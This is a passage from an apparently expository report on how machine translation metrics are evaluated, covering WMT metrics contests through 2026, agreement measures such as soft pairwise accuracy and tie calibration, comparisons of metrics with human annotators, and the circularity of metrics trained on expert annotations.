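Gao and colleagues tested the method by treating all the human scores in each dataset as the truth and hiding most of them. They compared 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference 95% of the time. With GEMBA, which asks a language model to score translations, the intervals based on GEMBA scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone.

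The usual significance test is unreliable for very small samples because it estimates λ and several variances from the same few annotations. In simulations with 20 annotated segments and no real difference between the systems, it found a significant difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random sign changes in the data would produce, kept the rate near 5%.

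The guarantee of unbiasedness also applies only to the average score that the experts would have given if they had annotated everything. If they all dislike a harmless phrasing, the estimate will reflect that dislike, and the metric will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. In the earlier example with a shared taste, a metric that measured only true quality would save 30% of the annotation, while one that also copied the taste would save 40%. The saving ratio is correctly higher for the second metric, because it better predicts the experts' scores.

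The intervals also don't allow for a change of experts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model disagreement between annotators. Their intervals account for the random choice of segments, so they indicate how much the result might change if the same experts had annotated different segments. A different team of experts might give an average outside the interval, and collecting more metric scores would not reveal this.

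## Yearly contests that rank metrics by agreement with human annotation

Few developers can pay for an expert standard of their own, so many choose a metric by its rank in WMT's yearly contest, which has run since 2008. The contest gives dozens of metrics the same test. But since 2021 WMT has changed the texts, the annotation scheme and the measures of agreement, and in 2025 some of the oldest metrics ranked above the newest.

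### How the contest works

WMT runs two linked contests. In one, translation systems all translate the same texts, and WMT pays people to annotate part of the output. In the other, teams that enter metrics receive the source texts, the translations and usually a reference translation, and return a score for every translation of every segment. The organizers then measure how well these scores agree with human annotations that the teams have not seen.

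In 2026 teams could not have seen the human scores before submitting, because WMT (2026) closed submissions on 2 August and expected those scores around September. Until then, an online leaderboard compared the entries with scores from simple metrics, so teams could check that their files worked without learning anything about the human scores. Each team could enter only two versions of its metric, which prevents teams from entering many versions and keeping the one that does best by chance. Teams also score challenge sets, which target particular kinds of error, but these do not count towards the ranking.

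The organizers add well-known older metrics as baselines and, more recently, general language models with a standard prompt. The 2025 contest included 48 methods: 9 baselines, 12 language models and 27 entries from teams.

The organizers use significance tests to assign ranks, going down the list of metrics from the top and starting a new rank whenever a metric is significantly worse than one already in the current rank. Lavie and colleagues warn that two metrics with different ranks may therefore be statistically indistinguishable.

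### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie between two systems like a clear win. If annotators rate system B barely above system C, a metric that scores C barely above B gets no credit for that pair. Soft pairwise accuracy extends the measure by taking statistical significance into account, according to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025).

For each pair of systems, the organizers compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. They randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual segments, repeat this many times, and count how often the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means that the second is, and a value around 0.5 means that the scores cannot separate them. For each pair, the metric earns:

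credit = 1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. Take three systems and two metrics:

| Pair | Human p-value | Metric 1 p-value | Metric 1 credit | Metric 2 p-value | Metric 2 credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
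| Average | | | 0.95 | | 0.73 |

Metric 2 puts all three pairs in the same order as the annotators, so its ordinary pairwise accuracy is 100%. Metric 1 reverses B and C, so it gets 67%. Metric 1 has the higher soft pairwise accuracy, however, because its level of certainty about each pair is closer to the annotators'.

The drawback is that annotators may be unsure only because their ratings are noisy. If system B really is better than system C and a steadier metric detects this, the metric scores lower even though it is right. A metric with no information about the systems scores around 0.5, not 0.

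### Segment accuracy with tie calibration

Ties are rare between whole systems but common between two translations of one passage, especially when both are good. Most metrics produce scores with many decimal places and almost never tie, so under a plain count of agreements they would be wrong on nearly every pair that the annotators scored equally.

*Ties Matter* (2023) introduced tie calibration to solve this. The organizers treat two metric scores as tied if the difference between them is below a threshold, and for each metric they choose the threshold that gives it the highest accuracy. They compare only translations of the same passage, then average over passages. Suppose a metric and a language model both score four translations of one passage:

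| Translation | Annotators | Metric | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.82 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 0.81 | 90 |
| C | 85 | 0.76 | 90 |
| D | 40 | 0.70 | 30 |

Without calibration, the metric gets five of the six pairs right and misses the tie between A and B. With a threshold of 0.02, it gets all six. The language model gets four, because it ties C with A and B. Calibration can't fix this, since no threshold can separate equal scores.

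This measure rewards fine distinctions and gives every pair the same weight. The metric gets as much credit for detecting the 5-point gap between A and C as for the 50-point gap between A and D, although a reader would care much more about the second.

### From 2021 to 2024

After Freitag and colleagues published their comparison in 2021, the organizers of the metrics contest began commissioning MQM annotations from professional translators, usually for three language pairs a year. Trained neural metrics led these contests. COMET-22, for example, was trained on earlier WMT ratings to predict a quality score from the source, the translation and a reference translation.

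The organizers kept changing how they measured agreement. At the system level, they used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023 and soft pairwise accuracy from 2024. At the segment level, they pooled all translations in 2021 and reported three different groupings in 2022, according to *Ties Matter*. Accuracy with tie calibration became an official measure in 2023, according to *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023).

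### The 2025 results

The 2025 contest had 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. Only Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean still had MQM annotations instead of ESA. The table shows averages over the 14 pairs with reference translations, which leave out English–Italian and English–Maasai:

| Method | How it works | Systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Segments (accuracy with tie calibration) |
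|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with a standard prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's reasoning model o3, given the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Language model with a standard prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini with a specialized prompt | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
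| MetricX-25 | Language model trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Smaller neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Language models were best at ranking systems. The top three metrics for individual segments were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore (0.553). None of the three was trained on human ratings, and chrF, which dates from 2015, does not use a neural network.

The segment scores are close, with YiSi-1 ahead of COMET-22 by about two pairs in a hundred. At the system level, however, both YiSi-1 and chrF beat COMET-22 by about 0.08.

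WMT also publishes an overall score, which averages the measures for ranking systems and ranking segments and so hides most of the difference between them. chrF got 0.672 and GPT-4.1 got 0.669, although GPT-4.1 was much better at ranking systems and chrF was much better at ranking segments.

The language models' low segment scores seem to result partly from the measure itself. A baseline that gave every translation of a passage the same score got 0.193, so the annotators must have tied about 19% of the pairs. A metric that guessed at random and never tied would get half of the other 81% right, or about 0.40. Eleven of the twelve language models scored lower than that, including Claude 4. But Claude 4 ranked whole systems very well, which would be very unlikely if it judged single translations worse than random guessing. It probably gave many translations the same round number, like the language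 model in the example, though missing answers could also have lowered its score.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a metric's lead must be before there is an 80% chance that annotators would find a significant difference between two systems. They put it at 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points is usually enough for the difference in BLEU itself to be statistically significant, so a significant gain of one BLEU point does not show that people would prefer the new translations. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they pool 14 very different language pairs.

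### Why the simple metrics did so well

chrF beat COMET-22 even though both produce fine-grained scores, so coarse scores can't explain the result. Lavie and colleagues call it surprising and offer several possible reasons. They had used a program to select hard-to-translate source texts. The segments were whole paragraphs, so there were fewer of them per language pair. The languages and translation quality also varied more than in earlier years. All of this could hurt a trained metric, which has learned mostly from single sentences in a few well-resourced languages.

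They also checked whether soft pairwise accuracy explained chrF's lead over COMET-22. Its p-values require a system's score to be the average of its segment scores, which is technically not true of BLEU and chrF. Switching to ordinary pairwise accuracy, which does not have this problem, only moved chrF from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.701. Leaving out translation systems that developers may have tuned to metrics closed most of the gap.

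The quality of the reference translations also mattered, because it limits any metric that measures similarity to a reference. The 2025 references were often very good, and in five language pairs annotators ranked the human reference above every machine translation system. In English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, they ranked it around the middle. In these three pairs, system-level agreement was lower by 0.152 for chrF and 0.163 for YiSi-1, while several language models that judged without a reference did better than in the other five.

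Some systems translated into the wrong dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, but this does not explain the result. Because chrF compares characters, it should detect such errors easily. Yet when Lavie and colleagues tested how well each method could identify translations that annotators had scored below 10, chrF reached an F1 of only 0.17 for Serbian, compared with 0.42 for COMET-22 and 0.73 for Claude 4.

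They do not list the switch from MQM to ESA among their explanations, though it is an obvious candidate. The 2025 data can't show whether the switch contributed, because no language pair was annotated with both protocols. If a metric did better in Japanese–Chinese than in English–Czech, the reason could be the protocol or the languages.

The results also depend on which annotators WMT used. It collected two ESA annotations of each translation, partly to score human annotators as if they were metrics. The second set arrived too late for a full analysis, so most of the published results compare metrics with the first set alone. ESA annotators often disagree about single segments, so a lead of two pairs in a hundred might disappear with different annotators, a risk the significance tests don't account for.

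### Did the choice of passages favour chrF?

In 2025, WMT annotated only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most from each other, to avoid paying people to judge nearly identical translations. It measured these differences with chrF, which was itself one of the metrics in the contest.

This might have helped chrF by removing cases in which it does badly. Suppose every system translates a sentence almost identically, but one drops the word "not". The translations differ by three characters, so the passage probably falls into the half that WMT left out. The error would barely change the chrF score, while a good language model would detect it.

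The selection could also have hurt chrF. When translations differ a lot in wording, some of them are probably good paraphrases, and chrF penalizes a paraphrase for not sharing characters with the reference. Which effect is larger is untested. A proper test would need human annotation of some of the passages that WMT left out. Anyone with the 2025 data could run a partial test without new annotation by checking whether, in the half that WMT did annotate, chrF's lead is larger on passages whose translations differ more.

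### What changed in 2026

For 2026, WMT changed the annotation, the references and the measures. WMT (2026) asked teams that could not cover all 21 language pairs to prioritize eight. It dropped English–Korean because it could not obtain human annotations.

All the human scores came from contrastive ESA, with three translations on the screen at once. In the version that Zouhar and colleagues tested, annotators score in steps of 5, and written descriptions explain each range. For example, a translation that scores 85 or more conveys the complete meaning and needs little or no proofreading. With only 21 possible scores, ties should be more common than on a free scale from 0 to 100.

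Garland and Berger (2026, *Pterodactyl*) entered a new task in which a program has to pick out error-free translations. They needed a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no, but they had only older ESA data to set it with and could not know how contrastive ESA would differ. They therefore preferred a prompt that worked fairly well over a wide range of thresholds to one that worked best at a single threshold on the old data.

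Translators no longer wrote the references from scratch. Depending on the language pair, a reference was machine output that either a person had corrected or a program had selected. *In the Blind* describes selected references for 16 language pairs. WMT's annotators scored these references alongside the competing systems to measure their quality. Such references save money, but they create a new risk for metrics like chrF. If a reference started as one system's output, chrF will favour that system and others with similar output.

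To score programs that mark errors, WMT replaced character F1 with the measure that matches errors in pairs, and gave a major error four times the weight of a minor one. Suppose an annotator marks a 10-character major error and a minor error elsewhere. A program marks a 20-character major error that contains the annotator's, misses the minor error, and marks a minor error where the annotator marked nothing.

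- Half of the program's major mark is right and its minor mark is wrong, so its precision is (1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0)/1.25, or 0.40.
- It covers the whole major error and none of the minor one, so its recall is (1 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/1.25, or 0.80.
- The harmonic mean is 0.53.

If the program had labelled the false mark as major, precision would have fallen to 0.25 and the final score to 0.38. The length of a false mark makes no difference under the new measure, whereas under character F1 a wrongly marked clause of forty characters counts ten times as much as a wrongly marked four-digit number.

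For scores on single segments, WMT switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) had proposed. PDP takes every pair of translations of the same passage and computes the Pearson correlation between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their metric scores. WMT used a "screen-based" version, which presumably compares only translations that an annotator saw together.

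PDP would reverse the result of the earlier example with four translations. The language model gets a PDP above 0.99 because it scores D far below the rest, and its failure to separate C from A and B barely lowers the correlation. The metric gets a lower PDP, although it ordered all six pairs correctly, because it scores D only slightly below C. PDP rewards a metric for getting the size of a difference right, but like other Pearson correlations, it is sensitive to outliers.

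### The 2026 results

The organizers presented their findings in Budapest in October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a schedule of the conference, gives the paper's subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reprints ten rows of the paper's results for the eight priority language pairs. Some of them appear here beside the 2025 results for the same programs:

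| Method | Systems, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2025 (accuracy) | Segments, 2026 (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 0.924 | – | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.920 | – | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.554 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.885 | 0.551 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.539 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.553 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.724 | 0.484 | 0.426 |

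spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and COMETKiwi-22 is related to COMET-22 but does not use a reference translation. Both system columns use soft pairwise accuracy, but the 2026 column uses a "source-based" version of it.

Language models now led at both levels, and by a wide margin on segments. Neither Gemini nor GPT used a reference translation. Llama 3.3, an older open model with 70 billion parameters, reached only 0.510 on segments with a prompt-based method. The small open models among the reprinted rows also did much worse than Gemini, so the finding in the paper's subtitle must be based on other entries.

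Tencent chose these rows to promote its own method, TransRubric, which has Gemini 3.6 Flash check a translation against a list of criteria. TransRubric scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the contest's own Gemini entry. These differences are tiny, and Tencent evaluated TransRubric after the contest, when the human scores were available, so the test was not blind as it was in the contest.

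### Where a changed ranking comes from

Within a single year, the contest compares metrics very fairly. Every metric scores the same translations, the annotators don't know the metrics' scores, and no developer chooses the test set or the measure of agreement. If Gemini beats COMET-22 by 0.126 on the 2026 segments, its developers cannot have produced the gap by picking favorable data.

Comparisons between years are much weaker. The five older programs in the table ranked differently in 2026 than in 2025, even though the programs themselves had not changed. On segments, COMET-22 rose from fourth to first, and BERTScore fell from just behind chrF to far behind it. All five also scored 0.09 to 0.20 higher at ranking systems. None of this can be progress in the metrics. The translations may have differed more in quality, the annotation may have been less noisy, or the eight language pairs may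 have been easier than the previous year's 14.

The rise of the language models is harder to interpret because the models themselves also changed. Gemini 3.6 Flash is newer and stronger than GPT-4.1. But the switch to PDP also removed a measure that had penalized language models for giving round numbers, and the new references may have weakened reference-based metrics. Any one of these changes would have moved the language models up relative to chrF.

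A researcher could separate some of these causes with little work. WMT has published the 2025 translations, metric scores and human annotations, so they could recompute that year's segment ranking with PDP. If GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 moved above chrF, the choice of measure would explain much of the surprising 2025 result. If chrF stayed ahead, the texts, the references or the weakness of the older models would be more likely reasons. To measure the effect of the annotation protocol, however, WMT would have to pay the same annotators to judge the same translations with MQM, ESA and contrastive ESA.

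## Tests that score human annotators as if they were metrics

Gemini's score of 0.736 on single segments in WMT's 2026 contest is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would have scored. If a second annotator would have scored 0.95, the best metrics are still far behind people, but if the annotator would have scored only 0.70, it may no longer be possible to tell from the contest which metrics are better. Researchers can estimate a human score by holding out one annotator's work, comparing it with the remaining annotations exactly as they would compare a metric's scores, and seeing where the annotator ranks among the metrics.

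### The human-parity study

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranked human annotators alongside the metrics from past WMT contests. It used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which professionals had annotated the same translations at least twice. One set of MQM annotations served as the standard, and the other human annotations were scored against it. These were additional MQM annotations, ESA scores, or ratings on a simple scale.

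No annotator could contribute to both sides of a comparison, since people agree with themselves more than with others. In 2020, six professionals had worked in changing groups of three. To apply this rule, Proietti and colleagues split them into three pairs and kept only the segments annotated by one member of each pair. Any such split fits 8 of the 20 possible groups of three, and even the best split kept only 681 of the 1,418 English–German segments.

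The table compares the best held-out annotations with the best metric on each test set. System scores are soft pairwise accuracy, and segment scores are accuracy with tie calibration, both in percent. The held-out annotations are MQM, except for English–Spanish, where they are ESA.

| Test set | Systems, best human | Systems, best metric | Segments, best human | Segments, best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
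| English–German, 2020 | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| Chinese–English, 2020 | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| English–German, 2022 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| English–German, 2023 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Human annotators were clearly ahead in 2020, but since then the best metric has usually matched or beaten them. The change looks more sudden than it was because Proietti and colleagues excluded metrics from comparisons on test sets they had been trained on. The 2020 annotations later became standard training data, so the 2020 comparison consists mostly of old metrics. The table also slightly favors the metrics because it compares the best of several dozen with one to three rounds of human annotation. Most of the small differences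 between systems' scores are not statistically significant.

Some of the other human results are much worse. In the 2022 English–German data, professionals who rated translations from 0 to 100 scored 66.6% on systems, below chrF's 73.1%. On the 2023 English–German segments, BLEU (50.1%) beat both rounds of ESA (46.7% and 49.7%) and one round of MQM (46.7%).

### How a professional can rank below BLEU

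Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that metrics have reached human parity. One of their reasons is that tie calibration may favour metrics, whose scores are continuous, over people, who give round numbers or count errors.

Proietti and colleagues' English–Spanish results show how large this effect can be. As in the 2025 contest, we can infer how many pairs the annotators tied from the score of a control program that uses only the source text. MQM annotators tied 61% of pairs and ESA annotators only 15%. With ESA as the standard, the MQM annotators could match it on at most the 39% of pairs they had not tied plus the 15% that ESA had tied, or 54%. The best metric scored 53.9%, so even a flawless MQM annotator would only have drawn level with it. The real ones scored 34.6%, below every metric that used the translation.

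System scores are averages over many segments, so ties matter much less there, and the system columns are the fairer comparison.

Proietti and colleagues also suspect that some of the annotation was poor. The MQM round that scored below BLEU came from Kocmi and colleagues, whose annotators had marked very few errors. The 2023 English–German comparison also used only the 145 segments that every group had annotated. When Proietti and colleagues dropped three groups to get 376 shared segments, the agreement on systems between two of the MQM rounds rose from 93.5% to 97.1%.

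The test sets may also be too easy. In English–Spanish, a control program that reads only the translation, not the source, scored 78.5% at the system level, against 80.1% for the ESA annotators, and it beat them at the segment level. Such a program cannot detect a fluent translation that has the wrong meaning. If it does as well as a professional, the test hardly measures the skill professionals are hired for, which is comparing text in two languages.

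These cautions weaken the case for parity but don't explain everything. On the 376 segments, Proietti and colleagues used each of three MQM rounds in turn as the standard. Each time, GEMBA-MQM, a method that prompts GPT-4 to list errors, agreed with the standard's ranking of systems at least as well as the other two rounds did, so an odd choice of standard can't explain its performance.

### Finding the errors

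People have kept a clearer lead at marking errors. To compare four language models with human annotators, Almaghout and colleagues gave the models an adapted version of the annotators' guidelines. The researchers then replaced each human round of annotation with each model's in turn and recalculated the agreement.

Results were mixed on MQM scores, where human agreement is mostly below the usual threshold of 0.667. In the 70 language pairs that Almaghout and colleagues had commissioned, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25, and significantly worse in 7. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better in 3 and worse in 55. But 20 of the 25 pairs where Gemini did better were among the 32 that did not involve English, where human agreement was lowest on average. On WMT's 2025 ESA scores, Gemini did better in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text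 type and worse in 20.

The F1 scores for marked errors count any shared character as a match. Each range covers the four models:

| Errors | WMT 2023, humans | WMT 2023, models | 70 pairs, humans | 70 pairs, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
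| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Register (such as a wrongly informal "you") | 0.00 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.04–0.12 |

The best models came close to human annotators on mistranslations and major errors but fell far behind on minor ones. For several rare error types in the WMT data, the annotators hardly agreed with each other either, so we can conclude almost nothing from a model scoring zero on them. For currency formats in the 70 pairs, the annotators agreed to some extent, so the models' lower scores more likely reflect a real weakness.

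None of the four was a leading model when the study appeared in October 2026, and the three open ones ran with little or no reasoning. Stronger models might close some of the gap.

WMT's 2025 contest included a similar comparison. Lavie and colleagues treated the second set of ESA annotations as an entry in the error-marking task and reported an average character F1 of 47% for people, compared with 9% to 13% for the automatic systems. But the human results they list for the 14 language pairs average 40%, and range from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai. Annotators often marked entire Maasai translations as wrong, and when two people both do this, their marks overlap almost perfectly.

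The human average falls to 27% without Maasai and the three languages in which systems often used the wrong dialect, language or script (Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian). The best system on average, Google's GemSpanEval, gets 10% on the remaining ten language pairs. People are still well ahead, but by less than in the headline result, and in English–Japanese their lead is only two points (12% against 10% for the best entry).

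### Catastrophic translations

Lavie and colleagues also entered the second annotator in their test of spotting translations that the first had scored below 10 out of 100. For each method, they chose the cut-off score that gave the highest F1. The last column is for a control program that sees only the source text:

| English into | Second annotator | Best automatic method | Source-only control |
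|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

So many of the Arabic translations were in the wrong variety that flagging every translation would have scored about 75%, and many automatic methods scored barely higher.

The second annotator beat every program in Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, but in Russian did no better than a program that was not given the translations. The two annotators evidently disagreed about which Russian translations were terrible, so the best program's three-point lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

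### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether a language model could replace an annotator, which an organizer can't determine from a ranking. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The researcher holds out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees more closely with the other annotators. The model wins if the share of items on which it does at least as well, plus a handicap, is significantly higher than the annotator's share. The handicap is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because the model costs less than they do. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of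 the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the other experts 18 times, the held-out expert is closer 22 times, and they tie on 60. The expert leads by 0.04, which is significantly less than the threshold of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.007), so the model wins despite being slightly worse. Passing the test therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, not that it is better than an expert.

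Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, none of them about translation. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt.

They also proved that a perfect judge under their test would predict the average of the annotators' scores when the scores are numerical, and their majority vote when the labels are categories. Suppose three experts give a translation penalties of 1, 5 and 6, and a model gives 4, the average. Whichever expert the researcher holds out, the model is closer to the other two. Yet the expert who gave 6 may be the best of the three and have found an error that the others missed. The test would still reward the model for predicting the group's average.

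When annotators agree poorly, a good model can fail the test because of them. If the remaining experts contradict each other, luck largely determines whether the model or the held-out expert is closer to them, so the test rarely finds a significant result. Calderon and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a failure may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. But researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether the model or the annotation is at fault.

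A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), can err in the other direction. It removes the requirement that the same people annotate every item, which many datasets cannot meet. It replaces one of three human annotations per item with the model's and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to grow by a tenth, so if people have an alpha of 0.40, it allows a fall of 0.06.

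Replacing one of three annotators with random answers makes two of the three pairwise comparisons meaningless, which cuts alpha by roughly two thirds. If alpha starts at 0.40, it falls by about 0.27 and the random model fails. If it starts at 0.05, it falls by about 0.03, while the permitted drop is 0.095, so the random model can pass. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random models began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That would rule out the test for English–Hindi and English–Thai in the data of Almaghout and colleagues.

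### What it means when a metric outranks a person

A metric may outrank a person because it judges translations better, because that person's annotations are noisy, or because it has learned the average habits of the annotators whose judgments are used as the standard. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these explanations is true, and more than one may be.

Researchers can test whether a metric beats a single annotator only because its scores are less noisy, by comparing it with the average of several held-out annotators. If the average overtakes the metric, noise explains the metric's lead over one person. In the earlier example of random errors, a metric with a true correlation of 0.7 narrowly beat a second expert, by 0.44 to 0.40. The average of three held-out experts would reach 0.52 and overtake it, but a metric with a true correlation of 0.9 would reach 0.57 and stay ahead. Researchers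 could already run a small version of this test on WMT's three rounds of MQM from 2023, by scoring the average of two rounds against the third.

A metric that outscores human annotators mainly where they disagree with each other, as Gemini did in the language pairs without English, may lead because their ratings are noisy. Outscoring them where they agree closely would be more impressive.

Averaging can't rule out learned habits, because the annotators may share them. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views of the right answer. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. To detect this conformity, researchers need a standard from people with different habits.

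In the English–Spanish data, COMET-22 scored 82.4% on systems against the MQM annotators and 86.9% against the ESA annotators, while the two human groups scored only 80.1% against each other. This is some evidence that the metric had not merely picked up one group's quirks, since such a metric would be unlikely to agree with both groups better than they agreed with each other. But both groups were professionals looking for errors, so the metric could still reflect preferences common to both groups that ordinary readers don't share.

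The most convincing evidence would come from cases where the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Omar and colleagues had such answers for CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known contents, which people had labelled with an average accuracy of 94%. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy on these photographs, but recognizing a cat leaves less room for shared taste than judging a translation.

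Translations contain some facts of this kind, such as numbers, names and the variety of the language. The human annotators judged the variety correctly in the Egyptian Arabic translations, but the four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested gave high scores to accurate text in Modern Standard Arabic, despite instructions to give it zero.

Settling most disagreements requires examining the disputed errors. In English–Hindi and English–Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other, and Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round was faulty. But the same pattern would appear if both rounds were careful and one team happened to share Gemini's preferences. New experts could settle the question by judging a sample of the disputed errors without knowing who marked them.

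## Metrics trained on the data that later judges them

Many metrics in WMT's contests are trained on the experts' annotations, which is the easiest way to pick up the experts' preferences. When a metric trained on one year's annotations agrees with the next year's experts, that is weaker evidence of its quality than the same agreement from a metric that had no access to expert annotations. Researchers have tried to measure how much weaker by changing the test texts, hiding part of the evidence from a metric, and varying the annotations it is trained on.

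### How Google trained MetricX-25

Google's team built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, an open language model, by making it output a single number instead of text. They then trained it on translations that people had scored, adjusting its parameters to bring its number closer to the human score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes two stages of training.

The first stage used direct assessments from WMT's contests of 2015 to 2023. These scores came mostly from non-experts but cover nearly 50 language pairs. The second stage mixed equal parts of direct assessments and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023. The MQM scores exist for only a few language pairs. In both stages, the team added some artificial bad translations of kinds rarely seen in the contests, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

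In the second stage, each example also carried a label for the type of score. The team labelled the MQM examples "MQM" and the direct assessments "ESA", because the 2025 contest would use ESA, which produces scores similar to those from direct assessment. MetricX-25 can therefore give the same translation two different scores, depending on whether the user wants to predict MQM or ESA scores. The team also removed the metric's upper limit of 25 on penalties, because WMT's annotators now judge longer segments, whose penalties can exceed 25.

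To choose the final version, the team used WMT's 2024 data. They also tested how the mix of training data affected agreement with the 2024 annotators. The table averages their results over the three language pairs with MQM annotations and gives their averages for the nine with ESA, all in percent:

| Training data | MQM, segments | MQM, systems | ESA, segments | ESA, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
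| Direct assessment only | 57.8 | 86.8 | 54.7 | 87.7 |
| MQM only | 60.0 | 84.7 | 54.2 | 86.5 |
| Both, in two stages | 61.1 | 85.8 | 55.1 | 87.1 |

Training the metric on MQM scores instead of direct assessments improved its prediction of MQM scores for single segments by about two points. It did not improve the prediction of ESA scores, and it made the ranking of systems slightly worse, even when judged against the MQM experts' scores. Some of what the metric learned therefore seems specific to MQM, since simply learning to recognize good translations should have led to gains on every measure. The evidence is weak, though, because the team trained each version only once and because direct assessments cover many more of the languages in the ESA data.

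### Why new test items do not break the circle

Organizers can prevent leakage, where a metric's training data includes the test translations or their human scores, by testing the metric on new translations. Circularity is harder to prevent. Suppose that WMT's professionals habitually mark "in order to" as awkward where "to" would do. A metric trained on their 2022 annotations would penalize the phrase. In 2024, professionals working from the same guidelines would penalize it too, even though all the test sentences were new. The metric's agreement with them would rise, but its scores would be no more useful to a reader who doesn't mind the phrase.

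The annotation scheme and common types of text, such as news, often stay the same from year to year, and the annotators may come from the same pool. Searching the training data for copies of the test sentences would not reveal whether a metric has learned patterns specific to these conditions. To detect that, researchers have to change the texts, the annotators or the scheme, and see whether performance drops more for trained metrics than for untrained ones.

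### Testing on medical texts

In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) switched to biomedical texts. They had linguists with medical experience use MQM to annotate abstracts translated by 21 participants in a 2021 WMT contest. The data cover 11 language pairs and about 25,000 segments. The team also commissioned new reference translations, had other linguists check them, and corrected the errors those linguists found.

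They compared each metric's segment-level Kendall correlation with the annotators on these texts and on WMT's 2022 test data:

| Metric | How it works | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, MQM version | Trained on direct assessments, then MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET, earlier version | Trained on direct assessments | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| GEMBA | Language model with a prompt | 0.280 | 0.159 |
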